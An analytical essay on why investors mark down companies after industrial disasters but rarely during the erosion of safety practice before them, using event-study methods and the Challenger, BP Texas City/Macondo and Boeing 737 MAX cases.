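# Why markets punish industrial accidents but not the erosion of safety practice that precedes them

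## The pattern and how a market penalty is measured

Investors usually mark down the company responsible for a large industrial accident within hours or days. Its share price often reacts little in the months and years before the accident, while its safety practice is getting worse. "Erosion of safety practice" here means a gradual weakening, before any accident, of the rules, staffing, maintenance, testing or commitments meant to prevent one. A "market penalty" is a loss that investors, lenders, insurers or customers impose on a company, not a fine or a court award.

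Three disasters are the standard examples. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, and shares in Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, fell the same day. In April 2010 a blowout at BP's Macondo well killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and BP's shares fell for weeks. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing's shares dropped sharply after the second crash. Investigators later described how safety practice had weakened well before each disaster.

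The puzzle matters because a market penalty is supposed to deter. *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility* (Corbet, Larkin and McMullan, 2020) describes the loss of shareholder value as a strong motive for companies to make accidents less likely. But if the loss comes only after the accident, it restrains managers beforehand only as much as they worry about an accident that may never happen while they are in charge.

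### What erodes, and what outsiders can count

The erosion concerns process safety, which is the prevention of rare, large accidents such as explosions and blowouts. Personal safety covers falls, crushed limbs, electric shocks and vehicle accidents. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, points out that most workplace injuries and deaths come from these everyday hazards, so a company's injury rate mainly reflects how well it handles them. He adds that nobody in aviation would judge the safety of flights by an airline's rate of staff injuries. Before Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia exploded, it had an impeccable injury record but managed its major hazards poorly.

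Oil companies have made that mistake. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005, a panel led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state, reviewed the company's American refineries. CBS News reported the panel's conclusion that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety. According to Insurance Journal (2012), the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, described the same habit at several companies when it reported on Deepwater Horizon. An investor who followed the injury rate at such a company would have seen improvement.

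Safety engineers therefore look for leading indicators, which are measures meant to show rising danger before an accident, such as overdue maintenance or repeated violations. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, contrasts them with lagging indicators, which record failures after they happen. For critical alarms, the proportion tested on schedule is a leading indicator, while the number that fail when operators need them is a lagging one.

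Hopkins showed that the guide uses its own definitions inconsistently, and argued that the label matters less than whether the events happen often enough to calculate a rate. A refinery can run for decades without a major explosion, so an observer can learn almost nothing about present danger from its count of explosions. Leaks and small fires are frequent enough to be useful. Texas City had several hundred leaks in the year before the disaster.

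Another reason a clean accident record is weak evidence of safety is that chance often decides whether a failure ends in a minor mishap or a catastrophe, as HSE notes. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (the Baker panel, 2007) warned that time without an accident may itself feed "a dangerous and growing sense of complacency".

### Who imposes the penalty

"The market" includes groups with different concerns. Shareholders own what is left after everyone else has been paid, so they take the first loss. Lenders mostly care whether the company can repay, and an accident that cuts a sound company's share price by a tenth may hardly trouble them. Insurers can raise premiums or refuse cover, but only for the harms their policies include. Customers can switch suppliers unless long contracts or a lack of alternatives prevent it.

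Most of the evidence concerns shareholders, largely because a listed share has a public price every trading day. By contrast, insurers and their clients negotiate premiums in private, and lost customers show up in the accounts months later. According to MacKinlay's (1997) *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, the standard introduction to the method described below, researchers could apply the method to debt with little modification but mostly study common shares.

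A better reason to use the share price is that it is an estimate of all the company's future profits, so it reflects what shareholders expect the other groups to do. Corbet and colleagues list higher future premiums, lost demand, a larger wage bill and lost reputation among the costs that a company cannot insure against, all of which lower expected profit. But the price also reflects expected fines, damages and clean-up costs, which are not market penalties. Researchers subtract these, along with the value of lost assets, and call the remainder the reputational penalty.

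### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price departs from its expected path around the date of a piece of news. The basic design has barely changed since the late 1960s. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, counted 565 papers reporting event study results in five leading journals between 1974 and 2000.

1. Fix the event date, which is the day investors first learned the news, and a short window around it. Ekkayokkaya and colleagues (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, advise making the window as short as possible.
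2. Take an earlier stretch of trading, for example the preceding 120 days, and fit a straight line to it: expected return = a + b × market return. Here b is the share's usual sensitivity to the whole market, and a is its average return on a day when the market stands still.
3. For each day in the window, subtract the expected return from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over the window to get the cumulative abnormal return.
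5. Compare that sum with ordinary noise. If daily abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of σ, their sum over L days has a standard deviation of σ × √L. By convention a result counts as statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty.

Suppose a company's shares have a = 0, b = 2 and σ = 2%, and one of its plants explodes before trading opens.

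| Trading day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the accident | −1% | −2% | −10% | −8% |
| Next day | +1% | +2% | 0% | −2% |
| Day after that | 0% | 0% | +1% | +1% |

The cumulative abnormal return is −9%. The second day contributed −2% even though the price did not move, because the rising market should have lifted the shares by 2%. Ordinary noise over three days is 2% × √3, or about 3.5%, so the threshold is about 6.8%, and the fall exceeds it. If the company was worth $50 billion beforehand, its owners have lost about $4.5 billion. If fines, damages, clean-up and lost assets account for $3 billion of that, the remaining $1.5 billion is the reputational penalty.

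The result shows only that the price moved by an unusual amount, not that investors judged the news correctly. A US Supreme Court justice once asked counsel whether event studies could separate the effect of the facts from an irrational reaction to them, and counsel answered that they were very effective at it. Fisch, Gelbach and Klick (2018), in *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation*, say counsel's answer was wrong because the method does not test whether a price change is rational.

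### Why the method suits accidents and struggles with erosion

A sudden accident is close to ideal for an event study. Everyone knows the date, few people expected the accident that day, and much of the first reaction comes within a few days. Even a poor estimate of the expected return does little harm, because Kothari and Warner put the average share's expected return at only about 0.05% a day, far smaller than a fall of several percent. The main problem is that prices swing more widely after a shock. In an example from Fisch, Gelbach and Klick, if a researcher assumes daily noise of 1% when it has risen to 2%, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 21%.

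Erosion of safety practice has no single date around which to measure a price change. If the invented company's shares lost the same 9% evenly over a year of 250 trading days, the daily effect would be under 0.04%. Noise over the year would be 2% × √250, or about 32%, raising the threshold for significance to about 62%. The test would have almost no chance of detecting the loss, although shareholders would have lost just as much.

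Larger samples only partly make up for a long measurement window. Kothari and Warner estimate that six companies are enough to detect a 10% effect every time if it falls on a single known day. If the effect is spread over six months, a sample of 200 companies detects it only 65% of the time. Errors in the expected return also add up over long windows. An error of a few hundredths of a percentage point a day is harmless over two days but grows to several points over a year.

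Gradual leakage causes a related problem, because an event study measures only the effect of news that investors had not anticipated. If the share price already reflects a one-in-ten chance of a bad announcement, the announcement will move the price by only nine-tenths of the full effect. MacKinlay gives the example of new regulations, which politicians debate for months while share prices gradually adjust, so studies of the final decision tend to find little effect. Word of missed inspections or departing engineers could spread among investors in a similar way.

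Company reassurances make eroding safety practice harder to detect in share prices. Fisch, Gelbach and Klick explain that a statement confirming what investors already believe should not move the price, even if the statement is false and the truth would have lowered it. A company that keeps saying safety comes first while cutting its maintenance budget may therefore show no abnormal return on any day. Its share price stays too high, and tests of daily price movements cannot detect this until the truth comes out.

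Researchers can get around part of this by studying dated warnings, such as an inspection report, a regulator's citation or a whistleblower's letter. This restores the short window, but the date marks the warning, not the erosion, and some investors may already have known. The best-known cases also involve one company at a time. In MacKinlay's calculations, a test on a single company with daily noise of 2% has only a 17% chance of detecting a 2% abnormal return. Gelbach's *Power and Statistical Significance in Securities Fraud Litigation* finds the same weakness in court cases, where experts typically examine one company's shares. Comparing reactions across companies can also mislead, because other news arriving at the same time can look like an effect. Cohn, Johnson and colleagues (2024) found false-positive rates of nearly 50% in some such comparisons, when the tests should have had a rate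 of 1%.

So a missing reaction does not show whether investors ignored the erosion. They may have ignored it, marked the shares down slowly, or reacted by an amount too small to detect.

### Three explanations and an objection

Three accounts of the pattern compete, and more than one may be true of the same company.

- Outsiders could not see the erosion. Engineers and managers held the important facts, as many accounts of Challenger maintain, and the accident was what brought them to investors' notice.
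- Investors priced the erosion correctly, as a small risk. A modest rise in the yearly chance of a rare disaster takes little off a company's expected value, so accurate pricing would itself produce calm beforehand and a sharp fall afterwards.
- Investors saw the erosion and discounted it, or even rewarded it. Cuts to maintenance, staffing or testing raise profits at once, while the accident may never come, may come after today's shareholders have sold, or may do more harm than the company could ever pay for.

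The famous cases may exaggerate the pattern. Writers remember Challenger, Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX because they were catastrophes, and rarely mention companies that let safety practices erode without having an accident. Some broader samples show no penalty even after accidents. Corbet and colleagues cite a study by Scholtens and Boersen of 209 energy accidents between 1973 and 2007, which found no significant share-price reaction, even to the costlier half. They also cite a study by Jones and Rubin of 14 oil and power incidents, which had the same result.

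Scholtens and Boersen's null result is much stronger evidence than Jones and Rubin's. With 14 events, MacKinlay's tables give between a 15% and a 46% chance of detecting an average loss of 1%, depending on how noisy the shares are, so Jones and Rubin could easily have missed one. With 200 events, the chance is at least 94%. The tables assume independent events and moderate noise, but Scholtens and Boersen's finding is still hard to attribute to chance. Other studies in the same review find average losses, mostly modest. Investors probably react weakly to most industrial accidents and severely to a few very large ones, which would make the three famous cases a poor guide to what a typical accident costs.

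## The view that outsiders could not see the erosion

The Challenger disaster is the best case for the view that investors stayed calm before an accident because they had not heard of the danger. A presidential commission later published the internal documents, and two economists studied trades in the contractors' shares on the day of the accident, one by one.

The shuttle broke apart because a joint failed in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Morton Thiokol built each booster from steel segments and sealed the joints between them with a pair of rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to reach the rings. When gas did reach them and burned some of the rubber away, engineers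 called this "erosion", but "damage" is clearer because this physical process is unrelated to the erosion of safety practice.

### Who had seen the O-ring record

The table gives the main steps in the commission's account and the outsiders known to have heard about each. Others may have heard informally.

| Date | What happened | Outsiders known to have heard |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test the joint opened slightly, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close | None |
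| 1978–79 | Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called the joint design unacceptable | Two O-ring manufacturers |
| November 1981 | The second shuttle flight returned with a damaged O-ring | None |
| December 1982 | Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup, so one failure could destroy the shuttle | None |
| February–March 1984 | A flight returned with damage in two joints, and NASA kept flying | The chief engineer of another contractor, United Space Boosters |
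| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, with the rings at 53°F, engineers found that gas had passed the first ring in several joints | None |
| April–July 1985 | In one joint the first ring never sealed and gas damaged the second. Marshall imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight | None |
| October 1985 | A Thiokol engineer asked a conference for help with the seals | About 130 technical experts |
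| 27 January 1986 | Thiokol's engineers advised against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them | None |

Each outsider knew only part of the problem. When Marshall engineers visited the O-ring manufacturers in February 1979, officials at one company said that the gap was larger than any they had seen and that a different kind of seal might be needed. George Morefield of United Space Boosters knew more because he attended a flight review. He wrote to NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, that the joint seemed more likely to fail than the one on the Titan, an Air Force rocket with a similar design.

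The conference audience came closest to being the public. In the teaching case *Being Asked to Soften the Urgency of the O-ring Problem*, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly recalls strict instructions from NASA to present the work as an improvement and not to mention its urgency. Nobody spoke when he asked for suggestions, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Frustration with Lack of Management Support*. Ten weeks earlier, Boisjoly had warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering in a memo that a failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". The memo, reproduced in the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials*, went to five people.

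An unusually diligent analyst might therefore have learned that Thiokol wanted advice about seals, but not that a crew was in danger. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, searched the contemporary financial press and found no analyst who had voiced concern about the O-rings. The day before the accident, one publication reported that analysts at the brokerage Kidder Peabody were bullish on Thiokol. *Fortune* reported the conference appeal two months after the accident.

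The best evidence for this view is that senior people at NASA did not know about the joint's problems either. The chief astronaut, John Young, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". NASA's chief engineer told the commission that he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982 that the second ring was unreliable.

Outsiders also could not see the dispute on the night before the launch. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber rings would be too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened, and in a bench test at 50°F a ring had failed to regain contact within ten minutes. The Rogers Commission recounts that Thiokol recommended on a conference call against launching with the rings colder than 53°F. A senior Marshall engineer said he was appalled. Thiokol's staff left the call for half an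 hour, during which an executive told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. Four senior NASA officials, including the launch director, testified that they never heard about the objection. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed*, the dispute first surfaced in a closed session of the commission the following month.

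Shareholders could hardly have known what the launch director did not.

### What share prices did on the day

The shuttle broke apart shortly after 11:39 a.m., and the Dow Jones newswire reported it at 11:47. Five minutes later the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Thiokol because there were too many sell orders. Shares in the other three main contractors kept trading: Lockheed, which managed ground support; Martin Marietta, which made the external fuel tank; and Rockwell, which made the shuttle and its main engines. Thiokol next traded at 12:36 on Nasdaq, and trading resumed on the New York exchange eight minutes later.

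The first four columns below come from Maloney and Mulherin, who took the NASA sales figures from Blose and colleagues. The last column is each company's fall divided by the share of its sales that came from NASA.

| Company | Early fall | Fall by the close | Sales from NASA | Fall per point of NASA sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | 6.0% (first trade after the halt) | 11.9% | 18.2% | 0.65 |
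| Rockwell | 6.1% | 2.5% | 11.9% | 0.21 |
| Martin Marietta | 8.5% | 3.3% | 11.0% | 0.30 |
| Lockheed | 5.1% | 2.1% | 8.5% | 0.25 |

By the close, Thiokol had fallen by more than six times its usual daily variation. None of the other three had fallen by as much as twice their usual variation, so only Thiokol's loss was statistically significant. The gap persisted over the next two months, and the other three kept pace with the market or beat it.

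Maloney and Mulherin argue that traders identified the responsible company within minutes. Their main evidence is the halt in Thiokol's trading, which is weaker evidence than it looks. Thiokol was normally the least traded of the four companies, at about 100,000 shares a day, so the same rush to sell would have overwhelmed trading in its stock first. When it reopened, it had fallen no further than Rockwell and Martin Marietta had at their lowest. The afternoon's trading is better evidence, because the others recovered while Thiokol kept falling. It is safer to say that investors had singled out Thiokol by the end of the day.

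That was still fast compared with the commission, which published its finding on 9 June, more than four months later. The physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated on 11 February that O-ring rubber stiffens in the cold. But the press was only days behind the market. On 29 January the *Chicago Sun-Times* reported speculation about the boosters, although a *New York Times* headline pointed to a leak in Martin Marietta's fuel tank. By 3 February the *New York Times* reported that Thiokol faced the closest scrutiny.

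### Did Thiokol fall most because it had most to lose?

James Surowiecki made the episode famous in his book *The Wisdom of Crowds*. Quiggin (2005), in *Crowds and market caps*, quotes his verdict that "the market was right". Information Transfer Economics' *efficient markets and challenger* (2016) objects that Thiokol simply depended more on NASA. If investors expected a long halt to shuttle flights, Thiokol's stock would have fallen most whichever part had failed.

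Surowiecki replied in the comments on Crooked Timber's *Crowds and market caps* (2005). He accepted that dependence might explain part of the gap, but pointed out that Thiokol was a small conglomerate that also made airbags, salt and chemicals.

The other three companies' shares fell on average about a quarter of a percent for each percentage point of sales that came from NASA. At that rate Thiokol should have fallen about 4.5%, the figure Maloney and Mulherin give. At Martin Marietta's rate, the highest of the three, it should have fallen 5.4%. By this rough test, dependence on NASA accounts for a little under half of Thiokol's 11.9% fall.

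The test is limited because it uses only three comparison companies and relies on sales, which are a poor guide to profits. The companies also did different kinds of work. Grounding the shuttle stopped demand for Thiokol's boosters, while the loss of an orbiter might bring Rockwell an order for a new one. Martin Marietta is the fairest comparison, because every flight used up one of its fuel tanks. Dependence on NASA could alone explain Thiokol's fall only if a dollar of its NASA sales was worth more than twice as much to shareholders as a dollar of Martin Marietta's. That is possible, but blame more likely explains most of the difference.

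Blose, Bornkamp and colleagues (1996) studied a wider group of NASA contractors in *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*. They found a significant average loss on the day of the accident, but any spread of losses was limited to companies that earned more than 5% of their revenue from NASA. Investors therefore took account of dependence on NASA, as the objection supposes. They also singled out Thiokol, although Blose and colleagues found that this happened "within days" rather than within minutes.

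Maloney and Mulherin add that Thiokol's loss of about $200 million in market value was close to the accident's eventual cost to the company. They count $7 million in settlements with the astronauts' families, $10 million forfeited to NASA, $40 million in forgone profit on repair work, and $150 million in profit on a later booster contract that Thiokol stopped bidding for. Most of that would count as a reputational penalty. The match is weaker than it seems because two of the four figures assume a 10% profit margin. Their own exposure test also attributes about $75 million of the fall to the expected delay, so only $125 million is left to attribute to blame, compared with $207 million in costs.

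### What a fast reaction implies about the years before

The argument that investors did not know about the O-rings before the accident is based on share prices. Investors correctly picked out Thiokol in an afternoon, without any announcement of the cause. If they had known about the O-rings, they would surely have marked the company down earlier, but they did not.

Nobody has established how traders singled out Thiokol after the Challenger accident, which is a weak point in the argument. Maloney and Mulherin found no reported trades by Thiokol insiders that day, though junior engineers did not have to report theirs. Little money was at stake in any case. Together, those who sold Thiokol between the accident and the trading halt avoided losses of about $114,000. Anyone who bought the other three shuttle contractors' shares as they fell and sold at the close made about 0.5%, less than the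 day's rise in the Dow Jones index.

If the sellers knew about the O-rings, that knowledge was available to the market before the launch but affected the price only after the explosion. If traders were guessing from the news and from each other's orders, they didn't need to know about the O-rings. Either way, the speed of the reaction doesn't show that investors would have responded to a worrying memo in 1985. After the explosion they knew that a loss had happened, whereas from a memo they would have learned only that one had become more likely, and they would have had to judge by how much.

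Maloney and Mulherin also checked Thiokol's shares on the days of earlier launches and found no unusual price moves or trading. This is consistent with investors seeing either no danger or a small one. If they had believed that each launch carried a 1-in-100 chance of a disaster that would cost Thiokol 12% of its value, each safe launch should have lifted the shares by 0.12%, which is too small to detect against normal daily variation of nearly 2%. Even in an average over all 24 earlier launches, a rise would be detectable only if investors had put the chance of disaster above about 1 in 16.

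The documents are therefore better evidence of investors' ignorance than the prices are.

### Why insiders miss it too

Outsiders might have relied on insiders to sound the alarm. Several engineers did, but the organizations around them gradually stopped treating the damage as alarming.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes that the book appeared on the tenth anniversary of the accident. Vaughan calls it the normalization of deviance, the process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its own safety standards. She found a repeating cycle in which a sign of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, managers accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. The safe return makes that level of damage seem normal, so the next sign has to be worse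 to stand out.

The events of early 1984 fit this account closely. After a flight came back with two damaged rings, Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers had calculated that at most 0.090 inches of rubber could burn away, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. Relying on that margin of about 5%, officials at the readiness review for the next flight accepted that some damage might occur. The standard now allowed nearly a tenth of an inch of damage, where it had once allowed none. The shuttle flew and came back with more damage.

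In April 1985 an O-ring in a space shuttle booster lost 0.171 inches to erosion, almost twice what engineers had thought was the maximum. They decided that a weak leak test before launch had failed to reveal a bad seal, so they raised the test pressure. But they already knew that higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and that these holes directed jets of hot gas onto the rings. As NASA raised the pressure in steps, the share of flights with trouble in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%, according to the Rogers Commission. Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, because it treated each safe landing as a reason to worry less about the next launch.

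Vaughan and the commission differ on how much the managers understood. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol had known or should have known that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan argued that most of them followed the rules and sincerely believed the risk was acceptable. There is evidence for both views. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-ring problem before the last flight, yet the readiness papers for that flight did not mention it. But even Boisjoly, the fiercest objector, told the commission that test results had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal temperatures.

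The disagreement matters for investors because a duty to disclose would have helped them if managers hid a danger they recognized. If managers had talked themselves into accepting the danger, disclosure would have passed their confidence on to shareholders. Thiokol's formal certificate of readiness for the last flight, signed on 9 January 1986, contained nothing about O-rings.

Barry Turner, a British sociologist who studied official inquiries into accidents, argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that a disaster has an incubation period in which events that contradict the accepted picture of the danger accumulate. People overlook or misread these events, often because each person knows only some of them. The O-ring record fits this pattern. A supplier knew that the gap was too large, Morefield knew the Titan's history, Thiokol's engineers knew about the cold, and NASA headquarters had seen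 a summary of the damage.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, focused more on pressure. His 1997 paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes organizations as working in a space with three edges: financial failure, unacceptable workload, and loss of control over the hazard. Managers push away from the first edge and staff from the second, so daily practice drifts toward the third. People feel costs and workload every day, but often discover the safety edge only by crossing it. In March 1983, less than a week before a launch, NASA waived its own rule requiring a backup for the shuttle's booster joint. Two officials said it did so to let the flight go ahead, though the official who signed the waiver denied any connection.

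Rasmussen's account is the most general of the three and the hardest to test, because almost any accident looks like a drift across a boundary in hindsight.

### The hindsight objection

All three theories come largely from studying disasters. Researchers start with an accident, work backwards, and find waivers, memos expressing concern, and lowered standards. They would probably find the same things at many organizations that never had an accident.

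Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 hazardous plants will have a disaster in the next decade, and that 9 of those 10 show clear warning signs. Suppose that 300 of the other 990 show the same signs. An investor who looked only at the disasters would correctly conclude that warning signs preceded 90% of them. But only 9 of the 309 plants with warning signs, or about 3%, will have a disaster. That is about triple the 1% rate among all plants, but an investor who predicted a disaster at every plant with warning signs would still be wrong about 97% of the time.

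Challenger illustrates the difficulty. The NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver said that people in the program regarded the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things" they had. Someone who read every internal memo in 1985 would have found the O-ring problem among many others, most of which never killed anyone.

Some of the danger could be seen without hindsight. On the night before the launch, managers looked for a link between temperature and O-ring damage by comparing only the flights with damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The pattern was clear once the commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300.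 Thiokol already had the data and had named cold as a factor a year earlier.

The managers left out the cases in which nothing went wrong, the same mistake a researcher makes by studying only disasters. The omission hid a real danger from the managers, and in accident research it can make ordinary untidiness seem to predict an accident. Investors who want to use warning signs need to compare cases that ended in accidents with cases that did not, and the signs have to be public. The signs at Thiokol were not public, but many of those at BP and Boeing were, and investors stayed calm anyway.

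## BP and Boeing: public warnings while investors stayed calm

Before Challenger, no public inquiry had examined Morton Thiokol's files. By April 2010, however, investigators had spent five years publishing what they found at BP's refineries and pipelines, so their reports on one accident served as public warnings about the next. Boeing falls between the two because Congress and the press exposed the worst of its record only after two 737 MAX airliners had crashed, but more than three years before a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in January 2024.

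In the tables below, a warning counts as public if a regulator, a court, the company or the press had disclosed its substance by the date shown. It counts as partly public if outsiders could learn of a problem but not how serious it was. All other warnings came out through later inquiries. Prices are market prices, not abnormal returns, unless labeled otherwise.

### BP's record before the blowout

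| Date | Event | What investors could know | BP's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2005 | An explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170 | Explosion public, causes not yet | A smaller abnormal fall than in the first days after the 2010 blowout |
| September 2005 | BP agreed to correct hazards at Texas City and accepted a record $21 million fine | Public | 499p to 686p over the year |
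| March 2006 | A pipeline at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska leaked about 212,000 gallons of oil | Leak public, state of the pipes partly public | 558.5p to 723p over the year |
| August 2006 | A second leak led BP to shut down part of the Prudhoe Bay field | Public | Down 2% to 623p |
| 16 January 2007 | The Baker panel reported on BP's five US refineries | Public | US-listed shares down 1.8% by late morning |
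| March 2007 | The Chemical Safety Board published its final report on Texas City | Public | 504.5p to 640p over the year |
| October 2007 to March 2009 | BP subsidiaries admitted crimes over Texas City and the Alaskan leaks | Public | The financial crisis hides any reaction |
| 30 October 2009 | The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, proposed an $87.4 million penalty over Texas City | Public | 562.5p to 599.3p in November, after 528p to 598p in October |
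| Early 2010 | Cement for the Macondo well failed laboratory tests, and some of the rig's crew told surveyors that people feared reprisals for reporting danger | Revealed by later inquiries | 552.3p to 639p up to 18 February |
| 20 April 2010 | The Macondo well blew out | Public | About 655p beforehand, about 303p on 29 June |

Most of the price ranges come from BP's annual filing to US regulators in early 2010. They are too coarse for an event study, but they would show a large and lasting fall.

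BP's safety problems were on public record before Texas City. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, started its account with BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland, which had a power failure, a burst steam main and a fire within two weeks in 2000. Britain's safety regulator concluded that BP's managers "did not detect and intervene early enough on deteriorating performance". In 2003 a gas line ruptured on a BP platform in the North Sea and flooded it with methane. It was only a near miss because the day was windy and nothing ignited the gas. BP admitted breaking the law by letting pipes corrode and paid a fine of $290,000.

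Investors learned of the Texas City explosion at once, but the reasons for it took two years to emerge. In 2002, after several dangerous releases, BP had considered removing the obsolete equipment behind the blast, but kept it partly because of cost. In 1999 it had set a target of cutting budgets by 25%, and it set the same target again in 2005, although much of the refinery was in disrepair. In March 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board said it had found organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the corporation. These facts were public for three years before the Macondo blowout.

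The Alaskan leaks showed similar problems in a different part of the company. The first went undetected for as long as five days, and investigators found that BP had maintained and inspected the pipes poorly. The second spilled only four or five barrels, but BP closed part of the largest oil field in the United States in response. Mail & Guardian reported that the closure would cut BP's worldwide output by about 2.5% and that the shares fell 2%. But some shareholders sued senior executives within weeks, alleging that BP had known about severe corrosion for years, according to Petroleum News' *Shareholders sue BP over Prudhoe Bay pipeline maintenance practices* (2006).

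### The Baker report and the OSHA penalty

The Baker report, written by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, gave BP's investors a clear warning. The panel found "toleration of serious deviations from safe operating practices" at all five refineries, along with apparent complacency about serious risks. It described the weakness in hazard analysis as systemic, and wrote that BP tended to focus on the short term and had not shown that it held executives accountable for process safety.

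BP announced the findings the same day through the London Stock Exchange's news service, telling investors in its *Statement on Safety Report* (2007) that the panel had identified "material deficiencies".

MarketWatch (2007) reported that BP's US-listed shares were down 1.8% by late morning, when falling oil prices were hurting the whole sector. Even if BP's own news had caused the entire fall, it would not be statistically significant for a share that ordinarily moves by 1% or more a day. Oil Change International's *BP Punished By Investors* (2007) recorded that a week earlier the shares had lost over 3% in a morning because oil and gas production had dropped more than expected. On this evidence, one quarter's disappointing production cost shareholders at least as much as a finding that safety management was weak across a whole division.

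Two facts weaken that comparison. Investors had known since October 2005 that the panel was at work, and BP had announced the early retirement of its chief executive, John Browne, only days before the report. BP's share price may already have reflected some of the bad news. The shares had lagged behind those of rivals such as Exxon Mobil during 2006, which is consistent with a gradual markdown for poor safety, but equally consistent with BP's falling output and the delays at its large Thunder Horse field in the Gulf of Mexico.

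Alongside the warning, BP also listed its remedies, which included a new safety function reporting to the chief executive, a 60-person audit team and a rise in refinery spending from $1.2 billion in 2005 to an average of $1.7 billion a year. The panel acknowledged "a major commitment" to better process safety but cautioned that only time would tell whether the measures worked. An investor could reasonably have believed that the report described BP's past practice and that the company had since changed.

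That reading was harder to defend by 30 October 2009. After a six-month inspection at Texas City, OSHA issued 270 notices for hazards that BP had agreed to fix four years earlier but had not. It also cited 439 new willful violations, meaning violations an employer commits knowingly, with intentional disregard for the law or plain indifference to safety. The proposed penalty was the largest in OSHA's history, and the previous largest had also been against BP.

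BP disputed all this, telling reporters that it believed it was in "full compliance" with the 2005 agreement, according to Mail & Guardian's *US issues record $87m fine to BP* (2009). It had some independent support. Duane Wilson, a former Baker panel member whom BP's board had appointed to monitor its refineries, had reported in March 2009 that the company was making good progress but needed to do more about overtime and accident investigations. The public evidence was therefore mixed, but the regulator had just found hundreds of problems when it inspected the refinery that blew up in 2005.

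The shares showed no lasting reaction. The announcement came on the last trading day of October, and the London price stayed above 562p throughout November, much higher than October's low. In January it reached 639p, its highest since mid-2008.

The whole proposed penalty came to about 0.05% of BP's value, since the company had about 18.8 billion shares, worth some $176 billion at November's lowest US price. BP would end up paying less than that. OSHA (2010) said it had counted 29 violations twice and had cut the proposed sum by about $6 million. In 2012 BP settled 409 of the 439 willful citations for $13 million, according to OSHA's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations*. The fine gave investors no reason to mark BP down in 2009, so any markdown would have had to reflect what the citations revealed about the company.

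### Refineries were not wells

None of these warnings concerned deepwater drilling. The Baker panel's charter covered five US refineries, the OSHA inspection covered one of them, and the Alaskan leaks came from pipelines on land. The National Commission, which had reason to look for earlier trouble, wrote that BP's recent drilling record in the Gulf of Mexico was "reportedly excellent". An investor who asked BP about safety on its rigs in March 2010 would probably have heard good news. On the day of the blowout, managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned and ran the Deepwater Horizon, were visiting the rig to praise the crew for seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work.

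The problems at Macondo became public after the blowout. Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well, had prepared a cement that repeatedly failed its own laboratory tests, and its managers let the job go ahead, apparently without first confirming a good result. Only weeks before the blowout, Transocean had commissioned a survey of its crews. Of the crew members who answered, 46% felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. The commission's wording leaves unclear whether that figure covers all the rigs and offices surveyed or the Deepwater Horizon alone. The surveyors nonetheless rated the Deepwater Horizon "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management, so even someone who had read the private survey might have been reassured.

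The company's management was the link between its refineries and wells. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists safety indicators, corporate governance and safety culture among the key issues in the blowout, which were also the Board's themes at Texas City. Insurance Journal reported that one of the Board's investigators, Cheryl MacKenzie, saw an "eerie resemblance" between the two disasters. The contract workers at Texas City had just returned from a lunch in honour of their safety record when the unit exploded in 2005.

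The resemblance is easier to see in hindsight. Still, an outsider in 2009 had grounds to expect more trouble somewhere in BP, though not to predict which well would blow out. BP had allowed serious hazards to persist at refineries in five places and on pipelines in Alaska. After Grangemouth, it had promised to learn lessons that investigators later found it had not applied.

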